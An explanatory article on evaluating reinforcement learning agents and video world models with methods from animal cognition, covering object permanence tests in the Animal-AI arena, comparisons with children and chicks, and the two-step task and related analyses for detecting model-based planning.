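### Two virtual laboratories

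Psychlab, which Leibo and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind, puts the agent in front of a large virtual screen. The agent answers by turning to look at an item, much as monkeys do in eye-tracking experiments. People can do the same tasks using a computer mouse.

Leibo and colleagues used Psychlab to study UNREAL, a leading deep RL agent at the time. Its eyesight was worse than a person's, even when both saw the same coarse image of 84 by 84 pixels. It also learned faster about large objects than about small ones. When a target worth 2 points appeared with a larger lure worth 1, UNREAL tended to settle on the lure, although it usually chose the target when the two were the same size. Someone who had seen only the test with the larger lure might have concluded that UNREAL could not learn which object was worth more. The researchers think that large objects have more influence on the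 weights because the network adds up its learning signals across the whole image. When they gave the agent a sharper view of the centre of the image, as the human eye has, its scores rose in all eight laser tag games they tried.

The Animal-AI environment is more like an animal laboratory. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) describe a fenced arena in which the agent, a small sphere, rolls about collecting green and yellow balls that stand for food. Entering a red zone on the floor brings a penalty and ends the run. Experimenters can add ramps, tunnels, boxes, and solid or transparent walls. They can also turn off the lights, so that the agent receives only a black image.

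Beyret and colleagues took three principles from animal research. The subject should already have the basic skills needed to take the test, success should require the ability being tested, and the experimenter should rule out other ways of succeeding. The first principle is harder to meet with a network than with an animal, because an untrained network cannot walk round a wall. Researchers have to train it in such skills without training it on the test.

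The environment comes with a testbed of 900 tasks at ten levels, which range from fetching food in an open arena to finding hidden food and moving obstacles. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest for which these tasks were made. More than 60 entrants competed without seeing the tasks in advance, according to *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), which tested language models in the same arena. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in an updated account also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, tested two standard kinds of learning agent on the testbed. The better one would have come 25th out of 64 in the contest, just ahead of a program with a few hand-written rules. The level on hidden objects was hard for every agent and for children aged 6 to 10. Other researchers have inferred profiles of the competitors'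 abilities from their results, but a claim about one ability needs a more focused set of tests.

### Three ways to hide a goal

Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022) built such a set, O-PIAAGETS, in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*. The name is a play on that of Jean Piaget, the psychologist who began the study of object permanence in infants. In *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024) used three groups of O-PIAAGETS tasks to compare trained agents with children.

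Two of the groups come from a battery of tests for primates. In the cup task, the agent watches a goal (a ball of food) fall into one of three walled enclosures, then has to climb the correct ramp to get it. The ramps let the agent into an enclosure but not out, so it can choose only once. In the grid task, the agent stands on a large ramp and sees the goal fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. It then has to reach that hole and drop in.

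The third group comes from an experiment with chicks. Newly hatched chicks become attached to an object they live with and try to rejoin it when it moves away. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, raised each chick alone with a small object and let it get used to following the object behind one of two identical screens. They then made the object disappear and gave the chick two screens that differed in slant, height or width. The chicks consistently chose the screen that could be hiding the object, even if they had never been able to touch or peck it.

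In the virtual version, a goal rolls from the centre of the arena to one side and ends up behind a wall, while the agent cannot move. In some tasks, the lights go out while the goal is still equally far from both sides, and the goal is out of sight by the time they come back on. The agent then has to work out where the goal went, either from the direction it was rolling or from the fact that only one wall could be hiding it.

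Each group has control tasks with a similar layout in which the goal stays in view. In these controls, the cups have transparent walls or no walls, the holes in the grid are shallow, and the rolling goal stops in the open.

An agent could pass the cup and grid tasks just by searching where it last saw the goal. It would do the same if the goal had ceased to exist, so Voudouris and colleagues do not count this as object permanence. The blackout makes this rule useless, because the agent last sees the goal in the middle. An agent could also pass many of the chick tasks by going behind the largest wall. This rule fails on the cup task, where the three walls are equally wide, and on the grid task, which has no walls. A subject that does well on all three tasks can't be relying on just one of these rules, although it could be switching between them.

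### The agents and the children

The researchers trained ten agents. Five learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular model-free method, and the other five by Dreamer-v3, a model-based one. For each method, the researchers trained one agent on each of five programmes:

1. the basic tasks, such as fetching a visible goal or going round a wall (2 million steps)
2. the basic tasks and 300 control tasks (4 million)
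3. the basic tasks and all the control tasks (8 million)
4. the basic tasks, 300 control tasks and 300 hidden-goal tasks (6 million)
5. the basic tasks, all the control tasks and 300 hidden-goal tasks (10 million)

"Dreamer 3" is therefore the Dreamer agent that went through the third programme.

For comparison, Voudouris and colleagues tested random agents, which show how often aimless movement succeeds, and a rule-following agent without memory. The rule-following agent heads for any goal it can see, turns away from red zones, and goes round any wall in front of it. Thirty children aged 4 to 7 also played some of the same tasks with a hand-held controller, after a practice round they could repeat as often as they liked. Each agent faced 4,202 tasks, including 1,830 with hidden goals, while the children faced 38 with hidden goals.

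The table gives the percentage of tasks that some of these subjects passed. Where there are two figures, the first is for the control tasks and the second for the hidden-goal tasks.

| Subject | Basic | Cup | Grid | Chick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 34 | 13 / 7 | 9 / 3 | 7 / 3 |
| Rule-following agent | 99 | 42 / 11 | 58 / 4 | 68 / 49 |
| PPO 1 | 75 | 5 / 0 | 28 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| Dreamer 1 | 80 | 4 / 2 | 44 / 4 | 13 / 7 |
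| Dreamer 3 | 18 | 1 / 0 | 70 / 6 | 41 / 21 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11 | 6 / 7 | 21 / 6 | 27 / 25 |
| Children | 99 | 47 / 61 | 71 / 69 | 71 / 68 |

Only the children did well on all three tasks when the goal was hidden. Their control scores are less reliable because they come from only one cup task and two of each of the other tasks.

### What the failures show

In the cup task, all ten trained agents nearly always failed to get the hidden goal. They did no better on the control tasks, where the goal was in full view. None passed more than 6.5% of these, about half the rate of the random agents, so something other than the hiding must have stopped them. They may have been bad at using the ramps, or they may have headed straight for the goal and run into a transparent wall. The children also found the control version difficult.

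These failures are only weak evidence that Dreamer 3 lacks object permanence. Suppose an agent with object permanence would get hidden goals as often as visible ones. Dreamer 3 got the visible goal in only 1% of cup tasks, so we would expect it to fail about 99% of the hidden-goal tasks even if it had object permanence. If it lacked object permanence, we would expect it to fail nearly all of them. By Bayes' rule, ten failures in a row would lower the odds that it has object permanence by only about 11%.

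The grid task gives better evidence. Dreamer 3 got 70% of the visible goals but only 6% of the hidden ones. The rule-following agent, known to have no memory, showed a similar drop, from 58% to 4%. However, Dreamer 3 had trained on all the control tasks and none of the hidden-goal tasks, so unfamiliarity may explain some of its drop.

Dreamer 1 is a fairer case because it had trained on neither. It reached 44% of the visible goals and 4% of the hidden ones. If it could keep track of hidden goals as well as visible ones, it should have failed 56% of the hidden-goal tasks, but it failed 96%. Ten failures in a row would cut the odds that it has this ability by a factor of about 200 if the tasks were independent, but many are variants of one another, so the evidence is weaker than that.

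The scores do not show why Dreamer 1 failed. An agent that dropped into a hole at random would succeed in at least one of every 12 attempts, or 8% of the time. No trained agent did that well, so these agents probably often failed to enter any hole. Dreamer 1 may have lost track of the goal, or it may have kept a record of where the goal fell but never learned to go somewhere without a goal in view. It would help to know which hole the agents approached first, but Voudouris and colleagues left their analysis of the agents' choices out of their short paper.

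The PPO agents could also have failed for the simpler reason that their networks had no memory. The paper does not report whether they had one. Without it, the agents could not have kept track of a hidden goal, however long they trained.

In the chick task, Dreamer 3 reached 21% of the hidden goals and Dreamer 4 reached 25%, compared with 3% for the random agents. The rule-following agent, which had no memory, reached 49%. It probably came across the goal by chance, since there were at most two walls to go round. So although both Dreamer agents did far better than the random agents, their scores on this task are no evidence of object permanence.

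Dreamer 4 also did almost as well with hidden goals as with visible ones, as we would expect of an agent with object permanence. However, an agent that always headed for the same part of the arena could produce the same result, and Dreamer 4 had trained on some of the hidden-goal tasks.

Researchers can't find a rat that they know is competent except for having no memory, but they can write an artificial agent like that, such as the rule-following agent, and see how well it does. Voudouris and colleagues decided that an agent would have to beat both the random agents and the rule-following agent to provide robust evidence of object permanence. Beating both is not enough when every score is low. On the grid task, Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 each got 11 of the 192 hidden goals, while the rule-following agent's rate works out at about 7 out of 192, so they beat it but still failed 94% of the time.

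### Why wider training lowered basic scores

After training only on the basic tasks, Dreamer 1 passed 80% of them and PPO 1 passed 75%. The agents that had also trained on other tasks did much worse. The other four Dreamer agents passed between 9% and 18%, well below the random agents' 34%. PPO 2 and PPO 3 did about as well as the random agents, and PPO 4 and PPO 5 did much worse.

Voudouris and colleagues report this drop but do not explain it. The cause may be catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. Psychlab mixes easy trials in with the hard ones to reduce this risk. The networks may also have needed more training to handle a wider range of tasks. The winner of the Animal-AI competition trained for 70 million steps, seven times as long as any agent in this study. Chance may also have contributed, since the researchers trained only one agent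 for each combination of method and programme. Dreamer 5 had the longest training of the Dreamer agents but passed almost none of the tests.

Whatever the cause, most of these agents lacked the basic skills that researchers assume an animal has when they test it. Dreamer 3 failed four out of five basic tasks but got most of the visible goals in the grid, so its skills seem to have depended on the kind of arena.

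Voudouris and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings and training programmes they used. Even within those limits, the evidence for it is strong for only a few agents. Dreamer 1, and probably Dreamer 3, could not fetch hidden goals in a setting where they could often fetch visible ones. The tests could not have detected object permanence in most of the other agents, even if those agents had it.

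### Chicks that have never seen anything hidden

Chicks can pass tests of object permanence the first time they see an object disappear, so it may be fair to expect object permanence from agents like Dreamer 1, even though their training did not include the hidden-goal tasks. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched eight chicks in darkness and raised them with a single virtual object that never went behind anything. The object then moved behind one of two screens and stayed there for two minutes. All eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the correct screen.

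In another version of the test, a screen moved to the centre, covered the object, and went back to its side with the object still behind it. Seven of the eight chicks went to the screen rather than to the centre, where they had last seen the object.

Wood and colleagues then raised four chicks in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. The chicks saw this thousands of times, but when tested they still waited by the screen where the object had disappeared, as did four chicks raised in a normal world. Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching and that contrary experience does not easily change it. But this second experiment did not include the moving screen, so the chicks could have been going to where they last saw the object. The researchers also note that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from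 place to place do worse on object permanence tests, so experience has some effect.

An RL agent would probably respond differently to the teleporting object. If the reward were always behind the opposite screen, training would favour going there. An agent's failure to find hidden objects may therefore reflect what its training rewarded.

### Later tests of video models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 tests with newer RL agents. Most recent research on hidden objects tests models that learn from video, which researchers often call world models. These models do not act or receive rewards during the tests, but the results are still relevant to model-based agents like Dreamer, which need a world model that keeps track of hidden objects.

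*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) compared 14 models that generate video. Each model was given the first half of an animation and had to produce the rest. In one example, three balls rolled into a tunnel, and Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced four at the other end. In another, a ball was under the front cup of three on a turntable, which then turned halfway round. Seedance 2.5 showed the turn correctly but then revealed the ball under the cup that was now at the front, instead of the cup that had covered it. The ball had stayed where it was last seen, much as the shortcut in the cup task would predict.

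Zhang and colleagues also trained a model on 1.5 million similar animations. Human judges compared pairs of videos without knowing which models had made them, and ranked this model third overall and first among the four that continue a video from its last frame. Its rating implies that it would win about 78% of comparisons with the next best of those four. However, the test animations came from the same 150 generators as the training ones, and the models also differed in design. The judges were asked about realistic motion and fit with the text description as well as object permanence. The ranking also does not measure how often even the best model gets the physics right.

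Automatic judging also has problems. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (2026) describes a tree that disappeared from a generated scene. A model that interprets images mistook other trees for the missing one, while a tracking program correctly reported that it was gone. In other cases, the tracking program kept following a blob that no longer looked like the original object. The benchmark therefore counts an object as permanent only if it passes both checks.

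Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, looked for hidden objects inside a model. They studied V-JEPA 2, which has two parts. An encoder turns video into a list of numbers, and a predictor fills in the numbers for any region that the encoder was not shown. Xie and Alanwar made pairs of videos in which a moving ball either carried on or vanished. The two videos differed only in a region hidden from the model. They then measured which version the prediction was closer to:

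$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat z - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat z - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}$$

Here ẑ is the prediction for the hidden region, and the two *z* terms are the encoder's outputs when it is given each version in full. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. If *e* is positive, the prediction is closer to the version with the ball.

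For one size of the model, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes just after the ball disappeared, and in none about a quarter of a second later. But *e* had only dropped from 0.014 to −0.030. It was −0.094 when there had never been a ball, so the model retained a trace of the ball. The model also kept track of a moving ball for about a second when Xie and Alanwar hid most of the rest of the scene, as in its original training.

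The model lost track of a ball in a closed box even though the information was available to it. A decoder, a simple model trained to read information from a network's activity, detected whether the ball was in the box from the encoder's output with at least 91% accuracy for three and a half seconds. When Xie and Alanwar applied the same decoder to the predictor's output, it detected the ball in only 2% of scenes half a second after the box closed.

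A second model, Cosmos, shows how the choice of control can change the conclusion. When a moving box opened, Cosmos predicted a ball much more strongly if the box had held one than if it never had. This suggested memory, but the effect disappeared when Xie and Alanwar used a control in which a ball left the scene just as the box closed. The model had been predicting a ball somewhere in the scene, not specifically in the box. It did show memory of a ball in a box that stayed still.

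Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for just 3,000 more steps, using artificial scenes with containers. The share of test scenes in which it predicted that the ball was still in the box rose from at most 17% to 100%, and to between 85% and 97% with natural backgrounds. But the trained model now also tended to predict a hidden ball when the end of the video showed that it was gone. The training had given it a strong expectation that objects persist without teaching it to correct that expectation.

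The same training raised the model's score from 84% to 93% on IntPhys, a benchmark that tests whether models give higher surprise scores to physically impossible videos than to possible ones. Training without the container exercises raised the score to about 94%, but the model still could not keep track of a ball in a box. The benchmark score, like a reward curve, did not show that the two models had learned different things.

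These results suggest that targeted training could overcome the failures in the 2024 study, since it can make a predictive model keep track of hidden objects. But an agent also has to use what its world model retains. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, point out that current benchmarks can detect separate object-related abilities but not a failure to combine them. In the Animal-AI tasks, an agent has to see the goal, remember where it went and get there. The tasks are therefore a better test of whether abilities work together, but a failure is harder to explain. A Dreamer agent might fail the grid task because its world model stops representing the goal, or because its policy doesn't use a goal that the world model still represents. Testing the world model separately, as Xie and Alanwar did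 with V-JEPA 2, could show researchers which part to fix.

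## Testing whether an agent knows where its actions lead

To plan, an agent must know where each of its actions leads. Outcome devaluation tests for this knowledge in animals, but it yields few informative choices per subject, and it works on a network with frozen weights only with special arrangements. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task for people, which yields informative choices on trial after trial. Researchers have since given versions of it to monkeys, rats, mice and neural networks.

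### The two-step task

On each trial, the subject first chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* the other 30%, while action B does the opposite. Researchers call the more likely result a common transition and the other a rare transition. In each state the subject makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. The chances of reward drift between 25% and 75%, so the subject has to keep learning which state is better.

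Suppose action A rarely leads to state *b*, but this time it does, and the subject gets a reward there. A subject that repeats whatever it did before a reward will choose A again, while one that knows action B usually leads to *b* will switch to B.

Akam and colleagues simulated both kinds of learner. Their simplest model-free learner, called Q(1), stores a value for each first action. After each trial, it moves the value of the action it chose towards the reward, and ignores the state in between. Their model-based learner stores a value *V* for each state instead, and works out the value of an action from where it leads:

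$$Q(A) = P(a \mid A)\,V(a) + P(b \mid A)\,V(b)$$

The usual analysis measures the stay probability, or how often the subject repeats its first choice on the next trial. Researchers calculate it separately for rewarded and unrewarded trials, and for common and rare transitions. In the original task, Q(1) stays more often after a reward, whichever transition occurred. A reward makes the model-based learner more likely to stay after a common transition and less likely to stay after a rare one. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of the reward depends on the transition.

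### A model-free method produces the model-based pattern

Wang and colleagues gave a version of this task to a recurrent network with 48 memory units, trained by a model-free method. Action a1 led to state S2 with probability 0.75 and to S3 with probability 0.25, and action a2 had these probabilities reversed. One state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The better state was chosen at random for each block of ten trials, but the transition probabilities never changed. The network received its last action, its last reward and the current state as input.

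Suppose the network chooses a1 on the first trial of a block, arrives in S3 and gets a reward. Before this trial, each state was equally likely to be the better one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that S3 is better is now

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

The chance of reward on another visit to S3 is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the chance in S2 is 0.18. A model-based learner combines these with the transition probabilities:

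$$Q(a_1) = 0.75 \times 0.18 + 0.25 \times 0.82 = 0.34$$

$$Q(a_2) = 0.25 \times 0.18 + 0.75 \times 0.82 = 0.66$$

An agent that knows where its actions lead should switch to a2. The simple learner stays with a1, because a1 came before the reward. But a fixed rule can also switch without using transition probabilities, by choosing a2 after a reward in S3 or no reward in S2, and a1 otherwise. The table shows what each would do next after choosing a1 on the first trial.

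| What happened after a1 | Simple learner | Model-based learner | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2, reward | a1 | a1 | a1 |
| S2, no reward | a2 | a2 | a2 |
| S3, reward | a1 | a2 | a2 |
| S3, no reward | a2 | a1 | a1 |

With its weights frozen, the network showed the model-based pattern of stay probabilities, so it had learned something other than the simple model-free strategy, even though it was trained with a model-free method. But the fixed rule makes the same choices as the model-based learner in all four rows, so the stay probabilities cannot show that the network predicted where its actions would lead. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that their network may have used a model-free strategy with a suitable representation of the task.

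### How a simple learner can look like a planner

The stay-probability analysis can also give misleading results for the simple learner itself. Two earlier studies had raised this possibility, and Akam and colleagues worked out how it happens. They wanted to make the task more suitable for animals, which tend to give up on complicated strategies that bring little extra reward. In the original task, planning brings no measurable benefit. When both learners were tuned to earn as much reward as possible, Q(1) got a reward on 55.8% of simulated trials and the model-based learner on 55.7%. Choosing at random at both steps earns a reward on 50% of trials.

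Akam and colleagues therefore designed a reduced task. They raised the probability of common transitions to 80% and removed the second choice. One state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. Planning now brought more reward, with the model-based learner rewarded on 64.9% of trials and Q(1) on 59.4%. This difference matters for networks too, because training favours planning only if planning earns more reward.

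But in the reduced task, Q(1) also showed an interaction between reward and transition, even though it does not use transitions. The interaction came from the learner's preferences before the trial began. A choice is correct if it usually leads to the better state. A correct choice has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of producing a common transition and a reward, but a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance of producing a rare transition and a reward. For an incorrect choice, both chances are 0.16. If the learner chooses correctly on 75% of trials, about 92% of the rewarded trials with a common transition began with a correct choice, compared with 43% of the rewarded trials with a rare transition.

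The learner is more likely to choose correctly when it has a strong preference for the correct action. After a common transition and a reward, it therefore tends to repeat its choice partly because of what it learned on earlier trials. On unrewarded trials, the correct choices are mostly those followed by a rare transition. Together, these differences produce the interaction that researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

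An extra term in the analysis can correct for this. Logistic regression predicts the probability of staying, *p*, from a weighted sum of features of the last trial:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_R R + \beta_T T + \beta_I I + \beta_C C$$

*R* is positive after a reward and negative otherwise, and *T* is positive after a common transition and negative after a rare one. *I*, the interaction, is positive after a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one, and negative otherwise. *C*, the correction, is positive if the last choice was correct and negative if not. When Akam and colleagues included *C*, the interaction disappeared for Q(1). For the model-based learner, it shrank by about a third but remained clear.

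The correction may require more data, because *C* and *I* tend to rise and fall together, which makes their effects harder to separate. The results also depend on how researchers measure correctness. When the chances of reward drifted gradually, a simple correct-or-incorrect label removed only part of the false interaction. The rest disappeared when *C* reflected how much better one state was than the other.

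Wang and colleagues used the conventional analysis without this correction, and rewards in their task were even more reliable than in the reduced task. The artefact could therefore have contributed to their network's results. Even if a corrected analysis gave the same pattern, the network could still be following the fixed rule.

### Tracking rewards instead of planning

Akam and colleagues tested the fixed rule in a learner they call reward-as-cue. It uses the state where the last trial ended, and whether that trial was rewarded, as a cue for what to do next. This gives four cues, and the learner uses a model-free method to learn the value of each action after each cue. Once trained, it doesn't have to learn anything when the better state changes, because "reward in *b*, so choose B" holds whichever state is better.

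This strategy also earned more reward than Q(1) in the simulations. The last outcome indicates the better state 80% of the time, so, allowing for the swaps every 50 trials, the strategy should earn a reward on about 60% of trials. It also passes the corrected stay-probability test.

To distinguish the reward-as-cue strategy from model-based learning, Akam and colleagues used a version of the regression that measures how each of several past trials affects the current choice. The influence of past trials fades gradually for a model-based learner, whereas only the last trial affects the choice of an agent using reward-as-cue.

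Even this longer analysis does not distinguish the model-based learner from a latent-state learner. This learner assumes that either *a* or *b* is currently the better state. After every trial it updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule, allowing for a small chance that the two have swapped. It chooses A if *a* is probably better and B if *b* is.

Suppose the agent starts out considering the two states equally likely to be better, visits *b* three times, and gets a reward on the first two visits but not the third. With a 1 in 50 chance of a swap after each trial, its probability that *b* is better rises from 0.5 to 0.79 and then 0.92, then falls to 0.73. It still chooses B, whereas reward-as-cue would switch to A after the one unrewarded visit.

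The latent-state learner earned about as much as the model-based learner, and past trials had a similar gradual influence on its choices. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting explicit models to 100,000 simulated trials per learner, but they expect this to be harder with real subjects, who make fewer choices and may mix strategies.

The latent-state learner knows that its task has two hidden conditions, and what to do in each. Akam and colleagues call this a form of world model, although the learner never predicts which state an action will lead to. They suggest treating model-free and model-based learning as the ends of a spectrum. They think people in the original task are unlikely to use these alternative strategies, since experimenters usually explain the transitions to them and they complete only about 200 trials. Animals get much more practice, and networks get even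 more.

### What the network's memory needs to contain

*What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, by Alver and Precup (2021), proposes that a meta-RL network's memory acts as a belief about which task the network is facing. If so, a network like the one Wang and colleagues trained might work much like the latent-state learner.

Alver and Precup trained two kinds of network. One kept its memory between attempts at a task. They wiped the other's memory after each attempt, but from the second attempt onwards they gave it the task's identity as an input. When choosing between two levers, only one of which gave rewards, both guessed on the first pull and then chose correctly, averaging 9.5 rewards in ten pulls. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both searched on the first attempt and went straight to the goal on the second.

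The match suggests that the first network's memory held the same information that the experimenters gave the second. But a single attempt reveals which task it is, so the experiments do not show whether the memory can represent degrees of probability, as the latent-state learner's memory does.

Alver and Precup also argue that their account explains the model-based pattern that Wang and colleagues found. To update its belief correctly, they say, the network has to model the transitions of the current task. This is true in general, but not in the task that Wang and colleagues used. If we include the probability of reaching S3 after a1 in the earlier calculation, we get

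$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9 \times 0.5}{0.25 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9$$

The 0.25 cancels, because the transition is equally likely whichever state is better. The network could therefore form the right belief without representing that probability.

Nor does it need the transition probabilities to choose the best action. If *c* is the probability of a common transition, the difference in value between the two actions is

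$$Q(a_2) - Q(a_1) = (2c - 1)\,\big(V(S_3) - V(S_2)\big)$$

If *c* is above 0.5, the better action depends only on which state is better. The best policy is the same whether *c* is 0.6, 0.75 or 0.95, so the network can maximise reward without learning the value of *c*.

The network needs only to keep a running tally, adding one for each reward in S3 or failure in S2, subtracting one for each reward in S2 or failure in S3, and choosing a2 whenever the total is positive. No strategy would earn more in this task, because results in either state are equally informative about which state is better. Training has to link a positive tally to a2 and a negative one to a1, and this link reflects the fact that a2 usually leads to S3. But the network could learn this link between evidence and action without ever predicting the next state.

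None of this proves that the network lacked a model of the transitions. Wang and colleagues note that, in other researchers' work, recurrent networks came close to a planning method after training on random mazes. They think more varied training may lead to a more explicitly model-based strategy.

### Reversing the transitions

Akam and colleagues suggest also reversing the transitions, so that A sometimes becomes the usual way to *b* and B the usual way to *a*. After such a reversal, if *b* is the better state, the subject should choose A, but the latent-state learner would continue to choose B. In the reduced task, a learner that always knew which state was better would get a reward on 68% of trials before the reversal. If it kept the old link between states and actions, it would get one on only 32% afterwards, which is worse than choosing at random.

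A model-based learner that updates its estimates of the transitions can recover, and so can Q(1), by gradually learning which action now leads to reward more often. They differ in how they use a trial without a reward. Suppose a model-based learner knows that *b* is the better state, with an 80% chance of reward, but has no idea which action usually leads there. It chooses A and arrives in *b*. The probability that A is the usual way to *b* is now 0.8, so choosing A again has a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 chance of leading there. Even if this visit brought no reward, the learner has good reason to choose A again, as long as it still thinks *b* is better, whereas Q(1) would only lower the value of A after an unrewarded trial.

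In the reversing task, a model-based learner should therefore tend to repeat choices that led to common transitions, and should show a weaker interaction between reward and transition. A researcher who looked only for the interaction might conclude that the subject was not planning.

In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021), Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues trained 17 mice on a task of this kind. A mouse first poked its nose into a top or bottom port. This lit up a port on the left or right, where another poke might bring water. The transitions from the first port to the second and the chances of water both changed from time to time. The analysis covered 230,237 trials, all after the first three weeks of training.

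The mice chose the correct port 68% of the time by the end of blocks in which one side was better. They adapted faster when the transitions reversed than when the rewards did. This suggests that they made some use of the transitions, since Q(1) does not distinguish between the two changes.

The mice were more likely to repeat a choice after getting water, and also after a common transition, as a model-based learner should be. But the two effects did not interact for the most recent trial, which was closer to how a simulated model-free learner behaved. They did interact for earlier trials. The model that fitted best combined both kinds of learning with several other tendencies, including repeating old choices and forgetting options not taken.

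The mice also reached the side port faster after common transitions. Akam and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the mice expected the port to light up, because a mouse may simply have been preparing the movement it usually made next. Stronger evidence came from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, where activity predicted which side a choice would lead to. When the researchers interfered with this region, the mice made less use of the transitions they had observed but still repeated rewarded actions.

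The team also found that mice behaved very differently in a version of the task where the transitions stayed fixed. This fits the concern that animals with long practice on fixed transitions may not use the strategy the experimenter wants to study.

Wang and colleagues kept the transitions constant, so their results do not show how their network would respond if the transitions reversed. If it used the tally, it would identify the better state after a reversal but choose the wrong action. Failing this test would not prove that the network had no model of the transitions, because it might have stored the old ones in its weights, which can't change once they are frozen. A fairer test would include reversals in training, so that the network could learn to track them in its memory.

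A network trained with reversals has to choose its action based on both which state is better and where each action currently leads. It might do this by predicting the result of each action, or by storing the right response to each of the four combinations of these facts. Either way, it would have to track where its actions lead, which a network trained on fixed transitions does not need to do.

We can test whether the network can combine the two facts in a new way by leaving one combination out of training. Suppose it never experiences reversed transitions when S3 is the better state. The right choice in this case is a1, but the other three combinations also fit a simpler rule: choose a1 only if S2 is better and the transitions are normal. In the new case, this rule wrongly selects a2. If the network chose a1, that would be good evidence that it had combined the facts. Choosing a2 would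 be less informative, because training had never given the network a reason to prefer the more general rule.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

In the two-step task, the agent has one goal, to get rewards, and its best choices show only which action is more likely to lead to the better state. But if an agent accepts many different goals, the theorem that Richens and colleagues proved shows how to recover the transition probabilities themselves from its choices.

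The theorem requires an agent that sees the whole state and acts deterministically, in an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities must stay fixed.

A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then moving directly to another, or a choice between sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. If a competent robot attempts the repair, we can infer that the repair was at least roughly as likely to succeed as finding the engineer.

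**The procedure.** Suppose we want to know the probability *p* that doing action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Begin with action *x*. Then do *a* in state *s* a total of *n* times, reaching *s′* **at most** *k* times.
- Begin with action *y*. Then do *a* in state *s* a total of *n* times, reaching *s′* **more than** *k* times.

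After its first action, the agent can only keep returning to *s* and doing *a*, and how often *s′* follows depends on chance. Its first action therefore shows which result it is betting on. We repeat the question with larger values of *k* until the first action changes from *y* to *x*. We estimate *p* as (*k\** − ½)/*n*, where *k\** is the value of *k* at which the change occurs.

Suppose we gave such goals to a perfect agent in the task that Wang and colleagues used, to find the probability that a2 leads to S3. With *n* set to 10, the chance of reaching S3 at most seven times is 0.47, and the chance of reaching it at most eight times is 0.76. The agent therefore bets on "more than seven" when *k* is 7, but on "at most eight" when *k* is 8. The estimate is 7.5/10, or 0.75, which happens to be exactly the true probability.

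A less competent agent might change its bet too early or too late. If its chance of achieving each goal could be up to 20% lower than the best possible, it might change at either 7 or 8, since the two bets are almost equally good when *k* is 7. Our estimate would then be either 0.65 or 0.75. More tries give a better estimate but require the agent to handle longer goals, such as a 21-step goal for ten tries.

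Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover the probabilities from an agent that cares only about its next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach its goal, but not how likely. Its choices are compatible with a world in which every action has the same effects, and those effects could have any probability. At most, its choices show that one action is at least as likely to succeed as another. The same limit applies to the two-step task, because the best policy there does not depend on the exact value of *c*.

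### Testing the procedure on simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent was trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of up to 50 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most.

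Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem, but the procedure still worked well for agents that performed well on average. This matters because real agents are unlikely to be competent at every goal.

Longer goals reduced the error only up to a point. For the most experienced agents, increasing the goal length from 50 steps to 600 lowered it from 0.034 to 0.031. The remaining error was probably the agents' own. An agent with 10,000 steps of experience has tried each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

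However, all these agents were model-based by design. Each built an explicit model from its experience and used it to decide which way of achieving a goal was more likely to succeed. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an agent's model from its choices alone, but not that a model-free method would produce one.

### Objections to the theorem

The theorem covers only agents competent at many goals, so it doesn't apply to the network in the two-step task. But the proof uses only about *n* goals for each transition, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that simpler goals are enough. Each of these gives the agent a choice between two sequences, such as reaching *s′* five times in a row or missing it three times in a row.

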